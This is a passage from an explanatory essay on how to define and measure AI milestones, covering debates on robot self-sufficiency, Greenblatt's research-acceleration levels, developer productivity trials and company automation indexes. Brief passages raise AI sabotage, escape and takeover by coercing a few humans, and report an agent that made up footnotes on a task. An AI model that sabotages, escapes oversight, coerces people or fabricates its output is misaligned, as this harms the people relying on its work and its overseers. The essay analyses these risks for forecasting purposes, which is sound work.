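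Lee uses delivery robots as an example of machines that worked but spread slowly. Six years earlier, he had written about small robots that delivered lunches on a university campus and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though the hardware needed no breakthrough. He expects humanoid robots to take 10 to 20 years to go from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable machines, and he doesn't think such a prototype exists.

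Cotra replied that factories already produce thousands of humanoid robots, perhaps tens of thousands, and that the important question is why the robots aren't useful. She suspects their brains are the main problem, while Lee thinks it is their bodies. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades, while a robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor is not worth buying.

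Whether Cotra's date is possible depends heavily on the number of robots needed, as a rough calculation shows. If factories made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years, and would pass 100 million only in the fourteenth. At that rate, the millions of robots Cotra describes could be built by her date, but Lee's 100 million could not. If the robots also broke down as quickly as Lee fears, most of the early ones would be scrap by then.

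Lee's other argument concerns tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know which settings a particular machine needs. AIs that inherited the same factories could face the same problem.

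Cotra answers that companies would already have trained AIs on that knowledge, because automating those workers is profitable, and that AIs may become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee was not sure this would be profitable, since he suspects that factories have already automated most routine tasks and that the remaining workers are there to fix machines. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, pointed out that many upstream products, such as ores and machine parts, offer even less incentive to train an AI specially. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover those. Her answer to both therefore depends heavily on AI that learns unfamiliar physical work quickly, and current robots have not shown much of this ability.

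She also thinks the milestone might not need humanoid robots, because superintelligent systems could direct laboratory work that leads to tiny self-copying machines. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. They largely agree that the things to watch on the robot path are how many humanoid robots factories produce, how good the robots' hands are, and what the robots cost to buy and repair.

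### When effect and ability come apart

The main objection to all these milestones is that an effect on the world depends on much more than the AI. Customers have to buy it, regulators have to allow it and it has to be cheaper than the alternative. The effect may therefore come long after the ability, as the Samotsvety forecasters warned. The Open Philanthropy clarification gives the example of the industrial revolution, whose eventual impact may already have been practically guaranteed by 1810, although most of it had not yet happened. People who waited for the growth figures to change would have noticed too late to influence the outcome, and a warning about dangerous AI that relies on such figures could also come too late.

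The effect that defines a milestone can also occur without any new AI ability. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of the surveillance technology of their day could permanently change the power of governments. In that case, a milestone would be reached because of a decision to buy cameras.

By early 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, while AI's effect on the economy remained muted, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). But the benchmark may have overstated the model's ability. When an Epoch AI researcher gave AI agents three tasks from his own work, none of the results was good enough to use. One agent, asked to move an article from Google Docs to a newsletter site, made up the footnotes. Muted economic effects may therefore mean that companies are slow to adopt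 a capable AI, or that the AI is less capable than its scores suggest, and we can't tell which from economic figures alone.

Cotra accepts that her milestone depends on deployment and regards this as an advantage. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate as soon as AIs can handle every step of their own production, because automation will be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years in the AI industry, which is not heavily regulated and adopts new technology readily. Anyone who expects a longer delay disagrees with her about what will happen, and she wants forecasts to reveal such disagreements.

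Questions about what AI will be able to do can hide disagreements about its effects on the world. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a group of ten people, herself included, who answered a series of questions about AI. Seven expected AGI by 2030, and eight expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years, so at least five must have expected both. She was puzzled that anyone could expect AI to match the best human experts at everything within five years and still add jobs over ten. According to Cotra, Lee had written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary *cognitive* abilities within ten years, so if she had asked only about those in their debate, the two might also have seemed to agree.

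Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a decisive threshold. Their May 2025 essay in AI as Normal Technology, *AGI is not a milestone*, argues that no level of capability will lead to sudden impacts, because industries need many complementary innovations before they can use a new technology. They ask why, if AGI is so momentous, it isn't obvious whether anyone has built it, and conclude that a company's declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan told Cotra that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real work inside organisations, and that this limits how fast it can spread. Cotra asked whether AI might get better at transferring what it learns from areas where data is easy to collect.

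Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case about the economy, and the delivery robots support it. Their conclusion about safety is weaker, because an AI could sabotage its developer's work or escape without any other industry adopting it. They could fairly answer that one escape would not by itself amount to a sudden impact on the world, and that the larger harms in a threat model would still require AI to spread widely first.

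For most threat models, the better reference point is an ability, stated together with the effect the writer expects it to have. When the writer states both, a reader can accept that the ability is coming and still dispute the effect. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly advises people who expect AGI to change everything to name the specific milestone that would trigger the change and explain why (Toner 2026). One of her examples is fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI systems improving AI.

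Self-sufficiency is the main exception, because the extinction scenario depends on the machines being in place as well as on what the AI can do. Self-sufficiency would come far too late to serve as a warning, but Cotra suggests tracking how many humans the AI population still needs in the meantime. She guesses the number is now in the tens of millions. If it fell to a few thousand, a takeover would need only a small group of people whom the AI had coerced or won over. Lee thinks the number will stay far above that for a long time because, for example, a mine in Chile will still need someone there to do the last 1% of the work.

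## Levels set by how much AI speeds up AI research

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wanted a precise way to refer to an AI's capability in discussions of misalignment risk. His *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, published by December 2024, rates an AI by how much it helps an AI company's staff build more powerful AI. This effect happens inside one company, so unlike a change in economic growth, it doesn't have to wait for customers or regulators.

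Greenblatt worries most about AI that greatly speeds up research of every kind. He singles out AI research because speeding it up could quickly lead to much more capable systems. The scenario in which automated AI research produces systems that speed up that research further depends directly on how large the speedup is.

### What "3x" means

An AI accelerates research labour Y times if it helps the company make more powerful AIs as much as having its employees "run Y times faster" would. For example, a 3x AI is as useful for this as having staff who think, write code and attend meetings at three times their normal speed. Greenblatt adds several conditions to this definition.

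- The company may spend as much on running AI for its staff as it pays them in salaries.
- Staff have had a reasonable time, perhaps six months, to fit the AI into their work, and they use it widely. The company does not train the AI further during that time or find better ways of getting results from it.
- The comparison is with staff who have only the AI that was publicly available in January 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old.
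- Only software research counts. Faster design of computer chips does not.

A 5x AI would not necessarily make AI research five times faster, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Someone who thinks at five times the normal speed still has to wait three days for a three-day training run.

### The four levels

1. 3x AI. Greenblatt guesses that it would feel about as smart as an engineer in the bottom quarter of Google's new junior hires, but far more knowledgeable, faster and more persistent. It would also sometimes do really stupid things.
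2. 10x AI. This would feel about as smart as the median engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic and keep the same advantages, though it would still be somewhat less robust than a person.
3. Top-expert-dominating AI (TEDAI). This beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks that people can do by remote work, while being at least twice as fast and costing no more than five times as much.
4. Very generally superhuman AI. This is much more capable than people in general and greatly outperforms them at virtually all cognitive tasks, while also being faster. Greenblatt thinks it is very hard to say anything else about such systems.

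The experts whom a TEDAI must beat may also use only AI that was available in January 2023. Greenblatt rules out newer tools because if an expert deferred to an AI on everything, the test would compare the AI with itself. His rule also keeps the standard from rising as people's tools improve. Morris and colleagues left open whether the people in their comparison could use AI tools.

Others use the name more loosely. The AI Futures Project's short definition leaves out speed and cost, so an AI could meet it while being too slow or too expensive to meet Greenblatt's.

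Greenblatt defines the first two levels as multiples of staff speed and the last two by comparison with people, because a multiple becomes less helpful once human work is obsolete. He guesses that a TEDAI might accelerate research labour by a factor of more than 30, but calls the figure very unclear.

Greenblatt also expects people to disagree radically about how smart an AI feels. One reader soon disagreed with him, expecting a 3x AI to be smarter than he described and thinking that OpenAI's o3 plausibly already felt like a 60th-percentile junior hire at Google. The reader may well have been right. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering by only 1.4 times at the start of 2026, months after o3 came out. This suggests that an AI can seem as smart as a decent junior engineer long before it triples anyone's output.

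### From faster staff to faster progress

To estimate what each level would do to AI progress as a whole, Greenblatt assumes that two-fifths of progress comes from better software and that the other three-fifths carries on at its old pace. An AI that accelerates labour Y times adds a gain of Y − 1 to the speed of software research. A shortage of computing power for experiments then takes away some fraction *t* of that gain:

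overall speed = 2/5 × [1 + (Y − 1)(1 − t)] + 3/5

A 3x AI gives a gain of 2. If computing power doesn't limit the work, software research runs at 3 times its old speed and overall progress at 2/5 × 3 + 3/5 = 1.8 times. If a quarter of the gain is lost, software research runs at 2.5 times its old speed and overall progress at 1.6 times. If half is lost, software research runs at twice its old speed and overall progress at 1.4 times. The calculation for a 10x AI is the same but starts from a gain of 9.

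| Share of the gain lost | 3x AI | 10x AI |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.8x | 4.6x |
| 25% | 1.6x | 3.7x |
| 50% | 1.4x | 2.8x |
| Greenblatt's best guess | 1.6x | about 3.2x |

Greenblatt's guess for the 10x AI implies a loss of about 39%, well above the 25% he uses for the 3x AI. He compares the loss to tax brackets because computing power becomes a larger obstacle as labour speeds up, so the first doubling loses less than the fourth.

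He also suggests the square root of the labour multiple as a reasonable starting guess for software speed. That gives much lower overall speedups, about 1.3 times for a 3x AI and 1.9 times for a 10x AI.

By April 2026 he considered this model out of date and replaced it in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post on the blog of Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where he works. In the new model, the speed of software research is the labour multiple raised to the power 0.55, times the growth in computing power for experiments raised to the power 0.45. Software accounts for two-thirds of progress, up from two-fifths in the old model. If labour goes four times faster and computing power stays the same, software research speeds up by 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times, and overall progress by about 1.75 times. Doubling overall progress takes a labour acceleration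 of about 5.3 times.

Under the new formula, a 3x AI speeds up overall progress about 1.55 times, almost the same as before. A 10x AI speeds it up about 2.7 times, down from 3.2. Greenblatt thinks a labour exponent as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7 is somewhat plausible, which gives a speedup between 1.7 and 3.7 times for a 10x AI.

### Why labour and not total progress

Between the two posts, Greenblatt changed his estimate of how much a 10x AI would speed up overall progress, but the definition of a 10x AI stayed the same. If he had defined his levels by overall progress, two people who agreed about what an AI can do could still disagree about its level, because only one of them thinks computing power is the main obstacle to research. He wants capability levels to be mostly independent of such outside facts. Defining levels by the speed of software progress alone would have the same problem,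 because software progress also depends on computing power.

He accepts that his measure still depends partly on facts outside the AI. For example, a company that pays its staff more also gets a larger AI budget under the definition, so the same model could get a higher multiple there. A model that is good at coding and poor at choosing experiments will help a team of programmers more than a team of theorists. The multiple therefore describes an AI together with the company that uses it, which makes it slightly awkward for scenarios where the AI escapes.

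He also prefers the multiple to measuring the length of tasks an AI can do, partly because he isn't confident that task length will be the key variable.

### AIs that help to train other AIs

A harder problem is how to count work that no employee ever did. Companies train chain-of-thought reasoning models partly by having other AIs generate data and judge answers. A reader asked Greenblatt whether a company with the same budget, and staff who worked twice as fast, could have made an equally good reasoning model without this help from earlier AIs. The reader thought it plausible that the method wouldn't work at all without it. If so, the model that helped to train the first reasoning models may already have more than doubled research labour under Greenblatt's definition, although it was nothing like the AI he had in mind.

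Greenblatt replied that he counts only work that employees would otherwise do, or would typically do. He doesn't count all of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes and failures, because it consists of running AIs. He admitted that this made the definition less precise. A simpler definition would count only research engineering, which researchers could in principle measure with trials, but he thinks it would be less meaningful in the long run.

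The reader worried that the definition could also underrate a dangerous AI. An AI could be mediocre at the tasks people usually do but so good at mass-producing training exercises for other AIs that it set off an intelligence explosion while still rated below 2x. The reader thought this unlikely in the short term and accepted the looser definition as probably reasonable for now. One possible fix from the exchange is to count an AI as 2x if it doubles the labour people would typically do *or* makes overall progress more than 1.5 times faster. The second condition would catch the dangerous case, but it would make the rating depend on computing power again, which Greenblatt was trying to avoid.

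A reader of the Redwood Research post raised a related difficulty. Staff who worked faster but had no AI would write less code than ordinary staff with AI, because writing code by hand would still take them far more effort. They would spend their extra time on other things. The definition allows for this because it compares how useful the two situations are, not the work done in each. But people applying it have to judge the usefulness of a kind of working week that nobody has ever had.

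### Experts with knowledge nobody else has

Another reader pointed out a different weakness of TEDAI. Many jobs depend on detailed experience of one particular operation. For instance, an engineer in the supply chain for computer chips may know how to manage one process better than anyone else alive. An AI might be able to take over that job after a month of learning and help from the engineer, but not on its first day. As long as such jobs exist, the AI doesn't beat top experts at virtually everything. The reader therefore expected that, for an important period of the intelligence explosion, AIs would far outperform people on all the most important tasks and still not count as TEDAI.

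Greenblatt agreed that his definition was underspecified. He now means an AI that an employer would strictly prefer to any human expert, leaving aside narrow job-specific experience in fields such as mechanical engineering or drone research. The reader had mentioned a similar idea from Tom Davidson's model of how fast AI might take off, in which a task counts as "readily" automatable if organisations could profitably hand it to AI within a year of making that a priority. The reader thought a year was too long for milestones that may be only months apart.

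The reader also doubted Greenblatt's description of a TEDAI as roughly as smart as a top human expert. An AI that beats experts even at its worst tasks would probably have to be much smarter than they are at most other tasks.

Greenblatt later wrote that he wished he had included one more level, AI that can fully automate AI research. He thinks this level probably comes before TEDAI. A TEDAI could automate AI research if cost didn't matter, but it must also make up for every weakness relative to people, such as poor vision, and automating AI research may not require that.

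### Trials that timed people at work

Researchers can measure part of the multiple by timing people with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took about two hours each on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude models.

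Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, so the developers worked at about 0.84 times their normal speed. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning experts a 38% cut.

Becker and colleagues had the developers define each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so nobody could look more productive by splitting one job into five or by writing longer code. But the developers knew their projects extremely well and the projects had very high standards, which left less room for AI to help. The researchers warn that the result is limited evidence about other settings or later models.

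METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (a speed-up of about 1.2 times) and the new ones took 4% less (about 1.04 times). The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include zero effect.

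METR regards these results as unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and this problem will get worse as AI improves. METR thinks the true effect is likely to be larger than the trial measured.

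Another approach is to have a language model estimate how long finished work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) did this with 5,305 transcripts of seven of its staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, they did work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Both methods overstate the gain in useful work, because without AI people would have built less or built something different.

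### What people mean by "four times more productive"

Greenblatt's Redwood Research post separates four things that people may have in mind when they say AI has multiplied their productivity.

- Serial labour acceleration is his own measure, how much faster staff without AI would have to work to be equally useful.
- Parallel labour acceleration is how many times larger the workforce would have to be, with similar people and no AI.
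- Current work acceleration is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- The fraction of work done by AI can mean, for example, the share of lines of code it wrote.

Having ten times as many staff is much less useful than having the same staff work ten times as fast. Asking how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI also overstates the speedup, because people with AI take on more of the tasks that it makes quick. In April 2026 Greenblatt guessed that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times. He thought that if he asked engineers there how much longer their current work would take without AI, they might say 3 to 20 times.

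METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median answers to three differently worded questions about the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because a researcher might, for example, use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but doesn't improve the project much. The median estimate of the increase in value was 1.3 times for March 2025, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

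The survey used a convenience sample, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR examined the seven respondents who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see public output from two of them and was confident both were overstating their gains. It advises AI companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers instead of the people doing the work.

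Anthropic's figures are higher. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, describes a March poll of 130 research staff. The median answer was that, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, they produced around four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that the staff's answers referred to the kind of multiple he meant. His best guesses, both with low confidence, were about 1.55 times for research labour as a whole and 1.75 times for research engineering alone. If he became convinced of a real fourfold acceleration, he would expect AI to match human AI researchers in about two and a half years instead of five. He wants Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it.

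OpenAI's usage figures are even harder to convert into a speedup. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent work for every day of human work. But agents don't necessarily get as much done in an hour as people do, and over half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI says its agents are meaningfully accelerating research but doesn't give a multiple.

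### Working backwards from lines of code

Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to estimate how much more research the extra code implies.

He assumes that researchers spent half their time on code before AI, and that AI helps only with code. In a standard economic model, research output is then the square root of code output times the square root of everything else. Eight times as much code therefore produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

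The model assumes that researchers can partly replace other work with code, and Kwa checked what happens if this is difficult or very easy.

- If code and other work need each other, like left and right shoes, researchers would move their time from coding to everything else. Total code could then rise eightfold only if AI made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. Research output rises 2.75 times.
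- If code can replace almost anything, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding. AI would then need to make each hour of it only 4.2 times as productive, and research output rises 3.07 times.

The estimate barely changes because the amount of code people wrote rules out most combinations. A researcher who knew only how much AI speeds up an hour of coding would be much less certain.

Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps mainly with unimportant code, and to about 2 if AI-written code is also 1.83 times as long as it needs to be. He gets the 1.83 figure from METR's first trial and calls it sketchy. He settles on about 2.5 times, and colleagues at METR disagree. The weakest assumption is probably that Anthropic's researchers divide their time to produce the most research, because he suspects they may be writing extra code partly for fun.

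Kwa and Greenblatt both use an exponent of 0.55, but Kwa says that a 3.5-fold acceleration of labour would double the speed of AI research, while Greenblatt says that doubling the speed of AI progress takes a 5.3-fold acceleration. Greenblatt's figure is higher because he also counts the growth in computing power for training, which faster staff don't speed up. Under his formula, Kwa's central estimate of a 2.5-fold acceleration of labour would make overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. METR's October figure of 1.9 for Anthropic was for growth in benchmark scores, so it is closer to a measure of overall progress than to any of these labour estimates.

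The AI Futures Project uses such estimates to forecast when AI will take over coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, estimated that AI was speeding up coding 2 times in mid-2026, and thought the gain (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every five months. He expects a company to prefer its AI coders to its human ones at a speed-up of about 20 times. At that rate, the gain would take about 21 months to grow from 1 to 19. Starting from a speed-up of 1.7 times instead of 2 adds less than three months. Starting from 1.04 times, the lower figure in METR's second trial, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, adds almost two years.

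## Levels set by how much of AI research runs without people

Greenblatt's multiple compares staff who have AI with staff who don't, so it becomes less useful as people do less of the work. Cotra instead asks how much progress would slow if the people left. She writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that it would stop completely in every major sector of the economy. Tractors and combine harvesters have made farms far more productive than medieval ones, but if nobody could do any farm work, the machines would stand idle and everyone would starve.

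### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra names three points that a sector passes as it stops needing people.

1. Adequacy: the machines can keep producing something with no people at all, however slowly.
2. Parity: taking away the machines would slow the sector down more than taking away the people.
3. Supremacy: taking away the people would speed the sector up.

AI has reached supremacy in chess. A person with a strong program can draw against another program by accepting every move their own program suggests, so the person adds expense without improving the play.

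The made-up numbers below show how the levels fit together. The company's research pace with both people and AI is 100 in every row.

| Pace with people only | Pace with AI only | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | none |
| 50 | 5 | adequacy |
| 50 | 55 | parity |
| 50 | 80 | "full automation of AI R&D" |
| 50 | 110 | supremacy |

The fourth row uses a definition from Cotra's earlier predictions, under which AI research and development (R&D) is fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls the 25% pretty arbitrary and warns that people who expect powerful AI within a few years can easily double or triple their median forecast by choosing a different definition.

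The first two columns don't have to add up to 100, because people and machines depend on each other. AI can therefore reach parity while progress still depends heavily on people. Suppose a company's staff relied on AI so much that they could keep up only 10% of the normal pace without it. An AI that managed 15% alone would then have reached parity, although removing the people would still cut progress by 85%. Cotra describes full automation as somewhat better than parity, but in this company it would be very far beyond parity.

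Cotra doubts that AI research has reached even adequacy. She thinks that if giant teams of AI agents replaced everyone in the field, they would probably get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She isn't certain, because agents can already run for a long time, direct other agents and leave notes for one another, so tens of thousands of them might advance the field a little over several years while producing a lot of terrible code. She doesn't expect anyone to notice when AI research reaches adequacy, since no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it.

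### Six milestones and their dates

Cotra applies the three levels to two sectors, AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. She expects these two sectors to set the pace for all the others. AI production covers chips, chip factories, the firms that equip those factories, power plants and everything else that goes into making and running AI systems.

She expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, and wouldn't be totally shocked if it had already happened. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy another year after that. The last step would be the quickest because parity would give the field the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands.

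That last step is also the easiest to doubt. Millions of AI researchers would have to share whatever computing power the company has for experiments, and Greenblatt thinks extra staff are much less useful than faster staff. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could dampen the acceleration, though they still think at least some speed-up is plausible.

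Cotra expects the AIs that come out of this process to learn new skills, including robotics, mining and chip manufacture, from far less data than today's systems need. The three production milestones would then depend mainly on installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. Lee's doubts about robot hands and worn elbow motors apply more to this part of Cotra's forecast than to any other.

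Adequacy in production would be close to the self-sufficient AI that Cotra proposed in January 2026, and supremacy in production would be far beyond it. At that level, she thinks, people would be worse than useless at any physical task whose outcome an alien could judge, such as launching something into space or mining ore. Every country would depend entirely on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

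### The automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher

The AI Futures Project treats coding separately from the rest of research. Its first milestone, the automated coder, comes when a company would rather keep its AI coders than its human ones. A later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, is one a company would choose over the world's best human team working without AI.

Each milestone is a kind of parity, because it depends on which of two workforces a company would rather give up. The automated coder is parity for code alone, so a company with one might still need people to decide which experiments are worth running. The superhuman AI researcher covers all of research and sets a higher human standard than Cotra does, because the comparison is with the best team in the world, not just the company's own staff. A company could reach either milestone and still progress much more slowly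 without its human staff.

These forecasts change quickly. Kokotajlo bases his date for the automated coder partly on how long a task an AI must be able to finish with 80% reliability. According to the AI Futures Project, he cut that requirement from three years of work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt put the chance that AI R&D is fully automated by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, almost double his earlier figure of around 15%. He called his guesses unstable. In November 2026, the AI Futures forecasters thought the superhuman AI researcher was likely to arrive in 2027. Greenblatt made his estimate earlier in 2026, which may explain some of the gap, but "full automation" and "better than the best human team" are also different standards.

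### Epoch AI's task list

Both of these vocabularies describe end points. Epoch AI wanted a way to see how much of the work AI already does. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) argues that forecasters extend trends that are easy to measure, such as computing power or scores on coding tasks, and that these leave out much of what researchers do. The job is much closer to running five projects at once in a million lines of code, with no clear sign of success or failure, than to a tidy exercise like fine-tuning a small model.

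O\*NET, a database that economists use to study automation, breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, but it is too coarse for AI research. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Denain, Kwon and Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI proposal, therefore made their own list of more than sixty tasks in six categories. They split a task when its parts could plausibly be automated at very different times. One category covers operations, such as watching training runs for signs of trouble, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the service that customers use stable.

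They then rated, from 0 to 5, how far the AI of June 2026 automated each task. Anthropic later called these ratings "automation levels", or AL0 to AL5.

| Level | Part played by AI | Part played by people |
|---|---|---|
| AL0: not used | none | do everything |
| AL1: marginal | handy now and then for looking things up or polishing text | work as before |
| AL2: assists | speeds up or improves parts of the task | mostly drive, and review everything |
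| AL3: collaborates | does large chunks under close direction | make the decisions and put the pieces together |
| AL4: leads | does most of the task from a high-level request | supervise, correct and approve |
| AL5: autonomous | does the whole task | little or no involvement |

The ratings were the researchers' own judgments, which they call quite subjective. They also see two problems with counting automated tasks. Some tasks may not need automating, because AIs that can share information in other ways may never have to write each other summary memos. Future AI systems might also make progress by methods very different from those of present research, and a list of what people do now would then miss most of their work.

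### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Three months after Epoch AI published its scale, Anthropic used it to measure its own research. It built its index from internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Anthropic used its own Claude models to rate the tasks. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the result as one of three things the public should be able to track, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

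*AI is now building AI* (Raj) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Work that Claude leads is at AL4. Over 90% of the work in August was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5 in any area Anthropic measured. To reach AL5, a system would have to find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution with nobody involved.

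The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months reflects only the work that crossed one threshold, so a reader would need the full spread of ratings in both months to know how much the average rating has risen. If nearly all of that work was at AL3 in February, the average has risen by only about a quarter of a level. If much of it was at AL1 or AL2, the average has risen much more.

The other obvious weakness is that Claude was rating work it had helped to do, from records kept for other purposes. A rater that consistently overstated AI's role would distort the 26% figure more than the trend, unless Anthropic changed the rater or its instructions between measurements. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that no standard method exists.

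Even perfect ratings would not answer Cotra's question. At AL4, people still supervise, correct and approve the work. A company could have all its work at AL4 and still come to a stop within weeks if the supervisors left, so it would not have reached adequacy. Conversely, a company whose AIs could manage alone might require human approval for every step as a precaution, which would keep its share of work at AL5 at zero.

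The index therefore depends on what the company permits as well as on what its AI can do. Anthropic says it would expect the numbers to shift if AI companies agreed to slow down together, so the index fails the test of not moving with facts unrelated to ability. It also depends on how much AI output people are willing to read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If they approved the output without reading it, work would move from AL4 towards AL5 without Claude getting any better.

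### OpenAI's research intern

In the same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, each of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities.

An intern that finishes such a task under supervision is working at about AL4 on that task. OpenAI claims to have a system that can do this, while Anthropic claims that a certain share of its work is done this way. A company could have an excellent intern and use it very little, so the two announcements don't show which company is further ahead. Their figures for agent working time don't show this either, because Anthropic's six to one covers interactive agents and OpenAI's 3.1 to one covers its research organisation.

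"Intern" also suggests a person who will learn the job and need less help every month. OpenAI's agents still often needed human help on longer tasks. This is compatible with the definition, which requires only that they work under human direction, but many readers will probably imagine something more independent.

### Fast progress before full automation

Levels defined by the absence of people don't capture large speedups in research that happen while people are still essential. In a May review of the risk report Anthropic published in February, METR (2026) thought the report's argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate AI research before it could do all of it. Epoch AI says in a footnote that an intelligence explosion could start well before full automation, depending on how one defines it.

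METR later assessed Anthropic and found that progress on benchmarks had roughly doubled in pace, which suggests that the worry was reasonable. According to a summary by Globaia, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. But the AI mostly assists researchers. It cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

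Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend beyond tasks a computer can grade to messier ones that are hard to define. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He also promised the company's own analysis in the coming weeks.

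METR's estimates allow a rough calculation of one half of parity, the pace Anthropic would keep without AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, Anthropic without AI would fall back to about 1.2 times its earlier pace, or 60% of its present pace. The true figure is probably lower, since researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period. Across METR's range of speedups, from 1.3 to 3 times, the figure falls from about 82% to 47%. For parity, Claude working alone would have to match Anthropic's pace without AI. Nobody has measured how fast Claude would go alone, but METR's finding about the most important parts of training suggests that it would still be very slow.

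### The experiment nobody will run

Measuring the other half properly would mean sending a company's whole technical staff home for months and watching what the agents did. No company would risk its business that way, and the experiment would be dangerous if the AIs managed well without people. Even the milder experiment of having people work without AI ran into trouble when METR's developers refused to do it.

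Chan and colleagues, most of whom work at or have been fellows of the research centre GovAI, suggest a smaller version, in which three kinds of team do the same research tasks: people only, AI only, and people with AI. If the mixed teams did better than the AI-only teams, people would still be contributing something. If the AI-only teams did better, AI would have reached something like supremacy on those tasks. The result would depend on how skilled the people were and on the choice of tasks, since short, well-defined tasks favour AI working alone and long, ambiguous ones favour mixed teams. A few days of isolated tasks would also miss the failure Cotra expects, in which agents get stuck after weeks of building on their own mistakes.

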